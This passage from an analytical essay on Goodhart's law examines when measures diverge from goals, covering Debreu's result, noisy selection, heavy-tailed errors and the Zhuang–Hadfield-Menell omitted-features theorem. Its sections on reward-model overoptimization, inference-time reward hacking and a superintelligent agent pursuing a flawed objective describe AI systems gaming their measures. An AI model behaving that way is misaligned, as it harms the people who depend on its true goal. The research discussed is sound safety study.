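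Suppose that a scale u(s, c) reproduced the hospital's ranking, with safety s and comfort c each taking any value from 0 to 1. At every level of safety, the most comfortable treatment would score higher than the least comfortable one, leaving a gap between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1). These gaps would not overlap, because even the least comfortable treatment at a higher level of safety would score above the most comfortable one at a lower level. Every gap would contain a fraction, so each level of safety would have a fraction of its own. One can arrange all fractions in an endless numbered list, so one could list all the levels of safety in the same way. But no such list can include every real number between 0 and 1, so the scale cannot exist.

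Debreu's result undermines the claim that consistent choice requires a scale. Unlike the other premises, it also proves that for certain goals no numerical measure is order-equivalent, however well informed the regulator is. But a pair of numbers, compared in dictionary order, matches the hospital's goal exactly. Safety alone never ranks a worse treatment above a better one, so it is unhackable. This is compatible with the unhackability theorem, which covers only goals that a reward function can express. A single number is also enough if the hospital records safety and comfort as whole numbers from 0 to 999, because 1,000s + c then ranks every recorded pair correctly. The finiteness that John and colleagues see as a source of imperfection thus makes a single scale possible, although differences too small to record become ties.

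Incomplete preferences cause a different difficulty. Someone may have no preference between a career as a surgeon and one as a violinist, yet not consider them exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the surgeon would settle the choice, and often it does not. A single scale has to rank one career above the other or rank them equally, so it cannot reproduce these preferences. It can still preserve every preference the person does have and add rankings only where the person has none. With finitely many options, several scales together can match the preferences exactly, if an option counts as better only when it is higher on every scale. Incompleteness is therefore a good reason not to insist on one number, but it gives only weak support to the claim that no measure can match the goal.

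An inconsistent goal is harder to accommodate. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, one majority prefers A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. Any numerical scale gets at least one of these comparisons wrong. John and colleagues acknowledge that some social goals do not fit on a scale. Two commentaries, by Kurth-Nelson and colleagues and by Sacco, recommend giving up consistency and pursuing several measures that may conflict. John and colleagues reply that any system that decides consistently is equivalent to one with a single scale, but accept that a variety of measures can reduce or delay failure.

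When a goal ranks the options consistently and some scale orders them exactly as the goal does, the need to choose does not make the measure imperfect. Whether a regulator can find that scale still depends on what it can observe and predict.

### From an inexact measure to a diverging one

John and colleagues expect a measure to come under pressure when agents gain from scoring well on it and the system is "sufficiently complex". Their diagram shows actions that promote only the goal, actions that affect both goal and measure, and actions that raise only the measure. At a school, these could be discussions of topics outside the exam, ordinary teaching, and drill in exam technique, respectively. A regulator rewards exam results to encourage ordinary teaching, but teachers may turn to drill instead and give up the discussions.

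How far they do so depends on what each activity yields. Suppose ten hours are available and an hour of each activity has the following effects.

| | Education | Results if drill works well | Results if drill works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary teaching | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drill | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A teacher who spends four hours on discussion and six on ordinary teaching produces 16 points of education. If she comes to care only about exam results and drill works well, she will spend all ten hours on drill and produce no education. If drill works badly, she will spend all ten hours on ordinary teaching and produce 20 points, the highest possible. The exam and the goal then have the same best option, even though the exam still rewards drill and ignores discussion.

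The argument therefore requires both that agents can raise the measure without serving the goal and that doing so takes them less effort than serving both. John and colleagues write that such actions "often seem to be cheaper", generalising from cases like Hanoi. This is plausible, because an agent who is free to neglect the goal has more ways to save effort, but it allows for exceptions.

They also propose that the more complex a system is, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the measure is also the best way to serve the goal. They argue that complex systems have more ways of failing and are more prone to extreme outcomes, and that a regulator will find it harder to trace every action to all its consequences. A search for high scores, even one that consists only of random mutation, will sooner or later find shortcuts that raise the measure without serving the goal. They acknowledge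 that this hypothesis "remains to be rigorously tested".

John and colleagues call a system sufficiently complex if it has many causal routes to the measure that are partly independent of the goal, or many routes to the goal that are partly independent of the measure. If the routes to the measure are independent in this way, it follows almost by definition that agents can raise the measure without serving the goal equally, so a test would need a different definition of complexity. It remains uncertain which real systems have such routes. Complexity in the everyday sense does not settle this, since the same scale can weigh a brick and a living pig, even though the pig is far more complex.

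Even where the pressure exists, other forces can contain it. John and colleagues mention that divergence may be impossible for biological signals that an animal cannot fake because they depend directly on its condition. Regulators can also be under pressure. Suppose a company judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by the number of calls they make. The staff can improve their figures by keeping calls short, even when longer calls would sell more. The lost revenue gives the managers a reason to change the measure, and a company that never corrects such mistakes may go bankrupt. Competition of this kind limits how far a measure can drift, but it can take a long time and does not require the measure to be exact.

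### Adaptive targets, wilful misunderstanding and expert agents

Some commentators accepted the general pattern but explained it differently. Pernu wanted to describe it in terms of adaptive control instead of goals and agents. Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that deals with controllers operating under uncertain or changing conditions. A controller receives a signal about the state of a target and acts on the target in response. Proxy failure occurs when the target also adapts, and so alters the signal. The target and the controller are then two controllers adjusting to each other, and which one is in control can only be determined by looking at the larger system around them.

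John and colleagues welcomed the proposal but replied that a controller's target state is a goal under another name. They also doubted that the larger system always has the goal that matters, since a market may reward companies for making people addicted. Pernu's version is useful to the question of a perfect match mainly because it shows how much depends on whether the target responds to being measured. The weather, for example, does not adapt to meteorologists' thermometers, so nothing pushes the readings to become less accurate.

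The psychologists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers described agents who understand a goal but pretend not to. A landlord asks a tenant to do some weeding, and the tenant pulls up three weeds. A parent tells a child to put the tablet down, and the child puts it on a table and keeps watching. In both cases the goal is clear and easy to express. Ullman and Bridgers argue that people convey all goals through ambiguous words, and that listeners normally work out what the speaker means. On this view, the people of Hanoi probably understood that the request for tails was a request to kill rats, and could have wilfully misread a direct order to kill rats too. Reminding people of what both sides already understand may then work better than adding caveats, because each caveat creates another loophole.

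John and colleagues agree that such reminders can help, but hesitate to include these cases in their theory, because a request is not a quantity that anyone can maximise. The objection is also fairly weak in the Hanoi case, because residents could know exactly what the officials wanted and still earn a cent for every tail from a farmed rat. To withhold the money, the officials would have had to tell farmed rats' tails from others, so they would have faced the same problem of observation.

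According to Moldoveanu, measures fail because agents usually know more about their work than regulators do, which is why regulators hire them. His example is a salesperson who earns a commission of 10% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on everything above that. If she spreads $4 million of sales evenly over the year, she earns $400,000. If she books them all in one quarter, she earns $650,000. The company can close this loophole, but she is better placed than the company to find another.

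John and colleagues think this describes many organisations well, but point out that agents need no sophistication. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to claim one. In a 1920 study, 18 newborn opossums reached the pouch and competed for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret speed as the mother's measure of an infant's quality, and think selection for speed gave marsupial newborns their unusually strong forearms. An infant that puts its energy into its forearms can beat a healthier rival that develops more evenly. More knowledgeable regulators would therefore face fewer tricks, but they would still face some pressure.

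### Errors in trained systems

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make the stronger claim that trained machine-learning systems inevitably deviate from what their developers intended. They argue that developers should therefore accept a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

Their starting point is that training never quite achieves its own objective. Training looks for a model with a low loss, which is a score for mistakes. Let L(f) be the average loss of model f over all the situations it will meet. Let f* be the best model of any kind, f_c the best model of the type that the developers have chosen, f_d the model of that type with the lowest loss on the training data, and f̂ the model that training actually produces. Then

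L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L(f_d)] + [L(f_d) − L(f_c)] + [L(f_c) − L(f*)].

The first bracket is the optimisation error, caused by an incomplete search. The second is the estimation error, caused by having only a sample of data, and the third is the approximation error, caused by the limits of the chosen type of model. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three can be negative, so a single non-zero error proves that the model falls short.

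This is wrong for the optimisation error, because the model that fits the training data best may do worse in new situations than one from a search that stopped early. If the optimisation error is −0.2, the estimation error 0.2 and the approximation error zero, the trained model is as good as the best possible one. Such a coincidence is very unlikely in a large neural network, but in a small problem all three errors can disappear without one. A program that learns noughts and crosses can store a value for every position and practise until it always chooses a best move.

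These errors also mostly concern how well a system satisfies its measure, not how well the measure matches the goal. A pupil's failure to get full marks doesn't show that the exam tests the wrong things. The estimation error is a partial exception, because a score from a sample of situations is itself a stand-in for the score across all of them.

The claim that developers cannot write down everything they want bears directly on whether a perfect match is possible. Human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases open, so Maier and colleagues call a mismatch between the formal objective and the true goal "inevitable". Their evidence is that writing down these preferences in full is very hard and that nobody has managed it. This makes a mismatch highly likely for a general-purpose system but does not prove that an exact objective is impossible. They also observe that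 even one person's preferences rarely form a coherent scale. If that is right, there is often no single numerical goal for the objective to match, yet the rest of their argument treats the goal as a number.

Maier and colleagues then consider strong optimisation, relying on mathematical results for particular families of probability distributions. Pushing the measure higher may continue to help, stop helping or do harm, depending on whether extreme values of the goal are more or less common than extreme errors in the measure. They argue that developers cannot check in advance which are more common, because developers cannot express the goal mathematically. They consider harm a "plausible default" because the errors can grow in every respect that the measure ignores.

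That conclusion is much weaker than "inevitable". Not knowing which case applies isn't evidence for the worst one, and the paper gives a reason to expect extreme errors to dominate but doesn't prove that they do. Its recommendation to limit optimisation can still hold, because a limit may be worth its drawbacks even if harm is only fairly likely. How likely harm is depends on how errors are distributed among the highest-scoring options.

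## What choosing the highest score does to a noisy measure

Even when nobody games a measure and it errs only by chance, the option with the highest score is usually somewhat overrated, because both real merit and lucky errors raise scores. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional mechanism and distinguish it from three others. Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches options so unusual that the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal failure, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the two, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. In adversarial failure, other agents exploit the measure for their own goals.

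Selection pressure alone can cause regressional and extremal failure, so both can occur even when the options are inanimate, such as sites for a wind farm.

### Regression to the mean

The simplest model of a noisy measure is

M = G + E,

where M is the score, G is the value by the goal, and E is an error that averages zero and does not depend on G. Let G and E both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now take an option that scores 4. Since G and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, each supplies half of the score on average. A score of 4 therefore predicts a goal value of 2. For normal distributions with other spreads, still centred on zero, the prediction is

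M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)),

where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation. If the error's variance is only a third of the goal's, a score of 4 predicts 3.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The option falls short of its score, but its goal value of 2 is still higher than that of about 98% of all options.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how choosing the highest estimate affects decisions. Suppose a company estimates the value of three projects that are all worth nothing. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low and has a standard deviation of $1 million. The highest of the three estimates averages $850,000, so the chosen project will fall short of its estimate by that amount on average. With 30 such projects, the average shortfall is about $2 million.

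The curse weakens as the projects' true values move apart. The table gives the results, in millions of dollars, for three projects with equally spaced true values. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1 because of a simulation error.

| Gap between neighbouring projects | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best project |
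|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is greatest when the projects are equally good and it doesn't matter which one the company chooses, so it is a poor sign of a bad decision. As long as all the estimates are equally reliable and the company knows nothing else about the projects, a higher estimate always predicts a higher value, and the project with the highest estimate is the best choice. With a gap of 1, the company will choose wrongly 27% of the time, but no other way of using the same three estimates would do better.

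### Whether the effect can be avoided

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", and that an inexact measure necessarily diverges from the goal among the highest scores. This is nearly right for independent errors. A large positive error helps an option pass any threshold, whatever the option is worth, so the options that pass have an average error above zero. The exceptions are cases where errors never affect the choice. If three projects are worth $0, $5 million and $10 million, and no estimate is off by more than $2 million, the best project always wins and its error still averages zero.

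The statement fails more generally when errors depend on the goal. Halving every score in the standard normal model gives an option that scored 4 a score of 2, which is what such options are worth on average. The halved measure is still inexact, because an option that scores 2 may be worth 1 or 3, but high-scoring options are no longer worth less than their scores on average. Halving makes the errors depend on the goal, so the measure tends to underrate the best options and overrate the worst.

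The argument also assumes that the measure is inexact. If the error's variance is zero, the formula above returns the score unchanged. Regression to the mean results from a mismatch between measure and goal, so it gives no reason to think that every measure must have one.

### The Bayesian reply

Halving the scores is a simple case of the remedy Smith and Winkler recommend. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how good options of this kind tend to be, and combines it with each score to calculate the option's expected value. She then chooses the option with the highest expected value instead of the highest score.

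When some scores are more reliable than others, this can change the choice. Suppose again that goal values follow the standard normal distribution. One restaurant has a score of 4 from a handful of reviews, with an error variance of 3. Another has a score of 3 from hundreds of reviews, with an error variance of 0.5. The expected values are

4 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1 and 3 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2,

so the restaurant with the lower score is the better bet. The correction also removes the average disappointment. Each expected value already takes all the scores into account, and the scores determine which option comes out on top, so learning that an option has won adds no new information about it.

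This reasoning holds only if the prior and the error model are right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that some bias remains if the assumed prior is flatter than the true one. For example, if the goal and the error both have a variance of 1, but an analyst believes the goal's variance is 4, she will correct a score of 4 to 3.2 when the right figure is 2. By her own probabilities she should expect no disappointment, but the goal's true value will fall short of her estimate by 1.2 on average.

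A partial solution is a hierarchical prior, which uses the scores to estimate how much the options vary. If the scores have a variance of 2 and the error's variance is known to be 1, the goal's variance must be 1. But we can't tell from the scores alone how much of their variance comes from the goal and how much from error. Measuring the same options repeatedly helps to separate the two, but only for errors that change between measurements, because an error that recurs every time looks just like a real difference between options.

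A perfect correction cannot restore information that is missing from the score. In the standard normal model, an option that scores 4 has a predicted value of 2, but its actual value still has a standard deviation of about 0.7 around that prediction, and no arithmetic on the score can reduce it. If all scores are equally reliable, the correction doesn't change their order, so the company with three projects will make the same mistakes as before. The corrected measure is right on average but is not order-equivalent to the goal.

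### Rare, large errors

When value and error are normally distributed, a higher score always predicts a higher goal value. This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In the standard normal model, an option can score 4 with a value of 2 and an error of 2, or with a value of 0 and an error of 4. The first combination is about 55 times as likely, because normal distributions make one very large number much rarer than two moderately large ones.

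Now suppose that the probability density of both G and E at x is proportional to exp(−√|x|), which falls much more slowly. A score of 4 is 2.3 times as likely to come from error alone as from an even split, and a score of 100 is about 60 times as likely. Distributions like this are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is not, nearly all the very highest scores come from huge errors.

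In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results for errors that are independent of the goal. If the errors have a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected value of the options that meet a required score falls back to the average of all options as that score rises. If the errors have a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit instead.

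They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but it is only as bad as choosing at random. With independent errors, selecting high scores is never worse than that on average, because a more valuable option is always at least as likely to pass a given threshold as a less valuable one. The options that pass are therefore at least as valuable on average as the whole population. Noise can make selection worse than random only if the errors depend on the goal.

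In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine how the expected goal value changes as the required score rises. They call Goodhart's law weak if raising the required score is useless and strong if it is counterproductive. In their simplest cases, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the measure's errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected goal value rises with the required score and then levels off. If the errors follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, the expected goal value rises and then drops sharply towards 0.5, the average of all options.

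During that decline, a higher score suggests a worse option. Suppose the density of the errors falls as x^−3.5 and only options scoring at least 3 pass. A worthless option needs an error of at least 3 to pass, while a perfect one needs an error of at least 2. Under a power law, the larger the error an option needs, the further its error exceeds that minimum on average. The worthless options that pass therefore have an average score of 5, and the perfect ones only about 4.3.

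El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even when a measure correlates well with a goal, selecting a smaller top fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive if the errors are heavy-tailed, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. A correlation of 0.99 would then justify choosing the top 14% but no fewer, and choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

This rule does not always hold, as their results show. In one example, the goal and the errors both follow power laws, and the errors have the heavier tail. The rule sets the limit at selecting one option in 256, but the correlation among top scorers turns negative only at around one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, stricter selection moves the correlation among top scorers toward 1, so the measure becomes more accurate.

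### Errors that depend on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They also add a benign form, in which the correlation among top scorers fades to zero but the goal still rises towards its maximum, as in the standard normal model. They call the effect weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. Under these definitions, the power-law case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called strong is only weak, because the goal returns to its average, not its minimum.

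Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if better options tend to have lower errors. If goal and error are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that options scoring above a high threshold m have an expected value of about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

For the halved measure, a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = −0.5, so the expected value is m and there is no disappointment.

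According to the paper's abstract, dependence between goal and error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. This claim is too general because the result assumes that the goal varies more than the error. If the goal has variance a = 1, the error has variance b = 4 and their covariance is c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected value of the goal by a quarter of a point. But such a measure is negatively correlated with the goal across the whole population, so checking the correlation would expose the problem.

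Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous when they depend on the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors, and the expected value of top scorers falls towards zero, the lowest value possible. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which selecting high scores lowers the expected value without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. The worst options in that case have the heaviest-tailed errors, so they supply nearly all of the extreme scores.

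Extremal failure can create this kind of dependence without any randomness. Suppose an answer of L words is worth L − L²/1,000 points to its reader. Someone who has seen only answers of up to 100 words decides to score answers by length. A 100-word answer scores 100 and is worth 90, so the measure looks good. But the value peaks at 500 words, and a 1,000-word answer is worth nothing. Repeating the measurement would not help, because the word count is exact. The error comes from equating length with value, and it is largest for the longest answers.

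Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this sort of failure, which comes from too simple a model, from a change of regime, in which the relation itself changes beyond some point. Their example is the relation between height and wind speed, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Extremal failure can occur only if there are options outside the region where the measure works. For example, if no answer can exceed 100 words, the longest answer is also the best.

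### Experiments with reward models

The best-known experiment on selection by a flawed measure comes from machine learning. Chatbot developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They can then use its scores to choose among a chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far one can optimize for such a score before quality suffers. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true goal. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of the results. These smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, served as the flawed measures.

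In one part of the experiment, the chatbot wrote n answers to each question and the measure picked the highest-scoring one, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues gauged the selection pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistic for how far selection shifts the distribution of answers. For best-of-n sampling it equals

log n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 10 when n is 60,000. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed the curve

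d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the measure. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Training the chatbot on the measure also made the gold score rise and fall, but along a different curve. Larger reward models and those with more training data did better.

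Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, since they would make the gold score rise steadily. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure, in which selection reaches answers unlike those in the reward models' training data. Heavy-tailed errors could also have caused the fall, and the experiment did not rule them out. Kwa and colleagues later examined two other reward models. One model's scores on 16,000 ordinary texts were close to normally distributed. This favours the extremal explanation but does not settle the question, because the researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors.

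*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. More comparisons gave the measure more information about the goal and kept improving it, but very slowly. The largest gain in gold score at any amount of selection grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were strictly proportional to that square root, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%.

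Other recent work concerns when a fall occurs at all. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as "an inevitable property" of a broad class of selection methods. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that it depends on the measure. Let u be the fraction of answers that score lower than a given answer, and Q(u) the average true quality of answers at that rank. The expected quality of the winner among N answers is then

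V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

The factor N u^(N−1) weights the average toward the highest ranks. When N is 64, almost half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. V(N) can fall as N grows only if Q(u) falls over some range, where higher-scoring answers are worse on average. A measure can therefore rank most answers well and still rank the highest-scoring ones badly.

Their simulations with independent errors matched the theory. As N grew, results improved steadily for normal errors, levelled off for errors with exponential tails and fell for most heavy-tailed errors. For one heavy-tailed distribution that looks almost normal, results were still improving at N = 512, although the theory implies that this improvement must eventually reverse. When the worst answers had the most variable scores, even normal errors could make selection worse than choosing at random.

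*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when that kind of reversal begins. Suppose that the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed, with averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

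n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the averages differ by 1, this happens at about 7 answers when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and at about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25.

Such failures seem uncommon but not negligible in real reward models. Gui and colleagues tested 13 models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than average, and all six involved writing programs. One reward model did best when choosing between just two programs. Three others did worse than random choice no matter how many programs they chose from, and the worst of these lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. These tests cannot rule out failures with more than 32 answers.

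Results can differ even on the same questions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, and that more pessimistic scoring prevented the fall. Gui and colleagues used other reward models and up to 256 answers, and found no clear fall.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider much stronger selection, by an agent capable enough to find the highest-scoring outcome in a complex world. They prove that under certain conditions this agent does worse than one that acts at random, although an agent of limited ability can do well with the same measure. In their example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there harmlessly, while a superintelligent one pursuing an arbitrary objective rearranges the world. The proof assumes that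 almost all possible outcomes are far worse than the present state of affairs, so any mistake in the objective can do great harm. Avoiding disaster under these conditions would require a measure that contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designer values.

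## What happens to the things a measure leaves out

A measure can be free of noise and still leave out something that matters. A university department can count its publications without error, but the count doesn't measure how original the papers are. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, maximising such a measure pushes everything it leaves out down to the lowest possible level. The paper is about AI systems, but its model applies equally to a department or a government.

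### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature the goal depends on. A feature might be one person's well-being or the beauty of a city. Each has a lowest possible level, and the goal's value rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. Every state also has a cost, which rises with each feature, and a state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed limit. At the limit, no one can raise one feature without lowering another. The measure includes some of the features but not all, and it rises with each one it includes. The goal, the cost and the measure all change smoothly.

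If an agent changes the state until the measure is as high as it can be, and the state settles there, then according to the theorem every omitted feature is at its minimum. If one of them, such as the originality of a department's papers, were still above its minimum, the department could lower it slightly without changing the measure. This would save time, because original papers take longer to write. The department could use that time to write more papers, which would raise the measure, so the measure could not have been at its highest in the original state.

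The computer scientist Stuart Russell had earlier written informally that a system that optimises only some variables will "often" push the rest to extreme values. Under the theorem, this always happens, but only because its assumptions are strong. One referee wrote in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work".

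The proof works only if reducing an omitted feature frees resources that the agent can use to increase a registered one. If a feature uses no resources, the agent gains nothing by reducing it. Other omitted features help produce what the measure registers. A factory owner who counts only output has a reason to keep workers healthy if sick workers produce less, but only as healthy as production requires.

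Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the model, points out that the theorem also applies even when the goal does not depend on what the measure registers. Suppose the goal depends only on x, and an agent pursues y because the two have risen and fallen together in the past. If x and y draw on the same resources, maximising y drives x to its minimum. In this way, pursuing a measure can destroy the correlation that made it attractive.

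### Neth's example of happiness and beauty

Suppose that only happiness, x, and beauty, y, matter, that neither can fall below zero, and that the goal is x + y. The limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each further unit of happiness or beauty costs twice as much as the one before. Since both enter the goal and the limit in the same way, the best state contains equal amounts of each. That means 2^x = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and the goal's value is 6.64.

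If beauty is hard to measure, a planner may maximise happiness alone. Beauty then falls to zero, which still uses 2^0 = 1 of the 20 units available. The remaining 19 raise happiness to about 4.25. The goal's value, happiness plus beauty, is therefore also about 4.25.

Whether the planner has done harm depends on the starting point. If happiness and beauty both began at 3, the goal's value has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If both began at 2, it has risen from 4 to 4.25, even though beauty ends at its minimum in both cases.

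*Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, gives a reason to expect starting points like the first. It uses the story of Soviet factories that were judged by the number of nails they made and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If a factory starts with a mould that makes giant, useless nails, switching to a smaller mould improves both the number of nails and their size. But managers usually make such improvements early, because nobody objects to them. After that, any gain in one respect comes at the expense of another. This argument is plausible for a well-run factory, but less so for an organisation that has neglected easy improvements.

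### Why a further premise is needed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a state in which the omitted features are at their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives an example where it is the best state available. The resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, the goal is x + 2y, and the measure is y. Maximising y leads to y = 5 and x = 0, where the goal's value is 10. No feasible state is better, because each unit moved from x to y raises the goal's value by 1.

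This incomplete measure therefore has the same best option as the goal. It is still hackable, because x = 0, y = 2 scores higher than x = 4, y = 1 but is worth only 4 rather than 6. No incomplete measure in the model, even one with the same best option as the goal, can be order-equivalent to it, because lowering only an omitted feature reduces the goal's value and leaves the score unchanged.

To show that maximising the measure is harmful, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of value u, the set of all states that are within the resource limit and worth at least u, ignoring the features' minimum levels, must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, an agent that keeps moving in one direction must eventually either exceed the limit or bring the goal's value below u.

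The example of happiness and beauty satisfies this condition. Neither feature can exceed 4.32, however little there is of the other, so a large enough fall in one always outweighs any rise in the other. The example with x + 2y does not satisfy it, because an agent can keep lowering x by 2 and raising y by 1, which reduces the cost each time without changing the goal's value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if Compactness holds, maximising any incomplete measure brings the goal's value below any level u, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. If an omitted feature can still fall in the state that scores highest among those worth at least u, the agent can lower it a little and raise the score further. Every state with the highest possible score must therefore be worth less than u. If Compactness does not hold, the result fails for at least one incomplete measure.

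The harm can far exceed the gain. If beauty could fall to −10 in the first example, the planner would lower it that far to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32. The goal's value would drop to −5.68.

Compactness holds, for instance, if the cost and benefit of each feature don't depend on the levels of the others, each additional unit of a feature costs at least some fixed amount, and the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the feature increases. Diminishing returns of this kind are common, but independence between features is much less common. Medicine, for example, does more good for a patient who also has enough to eat.

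### Neth's objections and his two replacements

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not guarantee that the goal's value falls. The planner who started with 2 units each of happiness and beauty still did some good under Compactness, because beauty could not fall below zero. The theorem guarantees harm only when the minimum levels are low enough, and in practice they may not be.

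It is too strong because it excludes every goal for which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than −100, then every state within the resource limit is worth at least −100, and that set extends without end towards lower levels of the features. Neth illustrates this by replacing x + y with

1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

which ranks all states exactly as before but squeezes their values into the range between 0 and 1. Compactness no longer holds, yet the planner who maximises happiness still ends up in the same inferior state.

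This second objection refutes Compactness as a general account of when measures fail. It is weaker against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own conclusion that the harm can be unlimited, because unlimited harm is possible only if the goal's value has no lower limit.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state that is best according to the goal, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the measure drives all omitted features to their minimum, so under this condition it cannot lead to a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state in which this feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the measure makes things worse than they are now.

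With 3 units each of happiness and beauty, both conditions hold, because a state without beauty is worth at most 4.25, less than the present 6. With 2 units of each, only Minimal Balance holds, because a state without beauty can be worth 4.25, more than the present 4. In the example with x + 2y, neither condition holds.

The new conditions also assume less about the goal. Compactness depends on the goal's numerical values, so it can hold for one goal and fail for another that ranks all states the same way. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. Someone who doubts that beauty and happiness have exact values can therefore accept either condition.

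Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed sum. The measure represents only some of these people, and a good settlement would not leave the others with nothing. To defend Actual Balance, he suggests that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. For example, a department whose papers have some significance would do worse research if its papers lost all their significance, however many more it published.

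Both conditions are plausible, but accepting them comes close to assuming the conclusion. Once the theorem has established that omitted features fall to their minimum, Actual Balance is just the assumption that such a state would be worse than the present one. This makes the argument easier to test, since someone who knows the department can judge whether significance matters that much, but the theorem alone cannot show that an incomplete measure does harm. Minimal Balance is also not necessary for failure. Even when a best state has all the omitted features at their minimum, a measure can fail to pick out that state if it gives the wrong value to the features it includes.

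### Two kinds of loss

Neth distinguishes two losses that a measure can cause. The ideal loss is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state the measure leads to. The actual loss is the value of the starting state minus the value of that final state. The ideal loss is positive under Minimal Balance, and the actual loss is positive under Actual Balance.

In the happiness and beauty example, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39, wherever the planner starts. The actual loss is 1.75 if the planner starts with 3 units of each, but −0.25, which is a gain, if the planner starts with 2.

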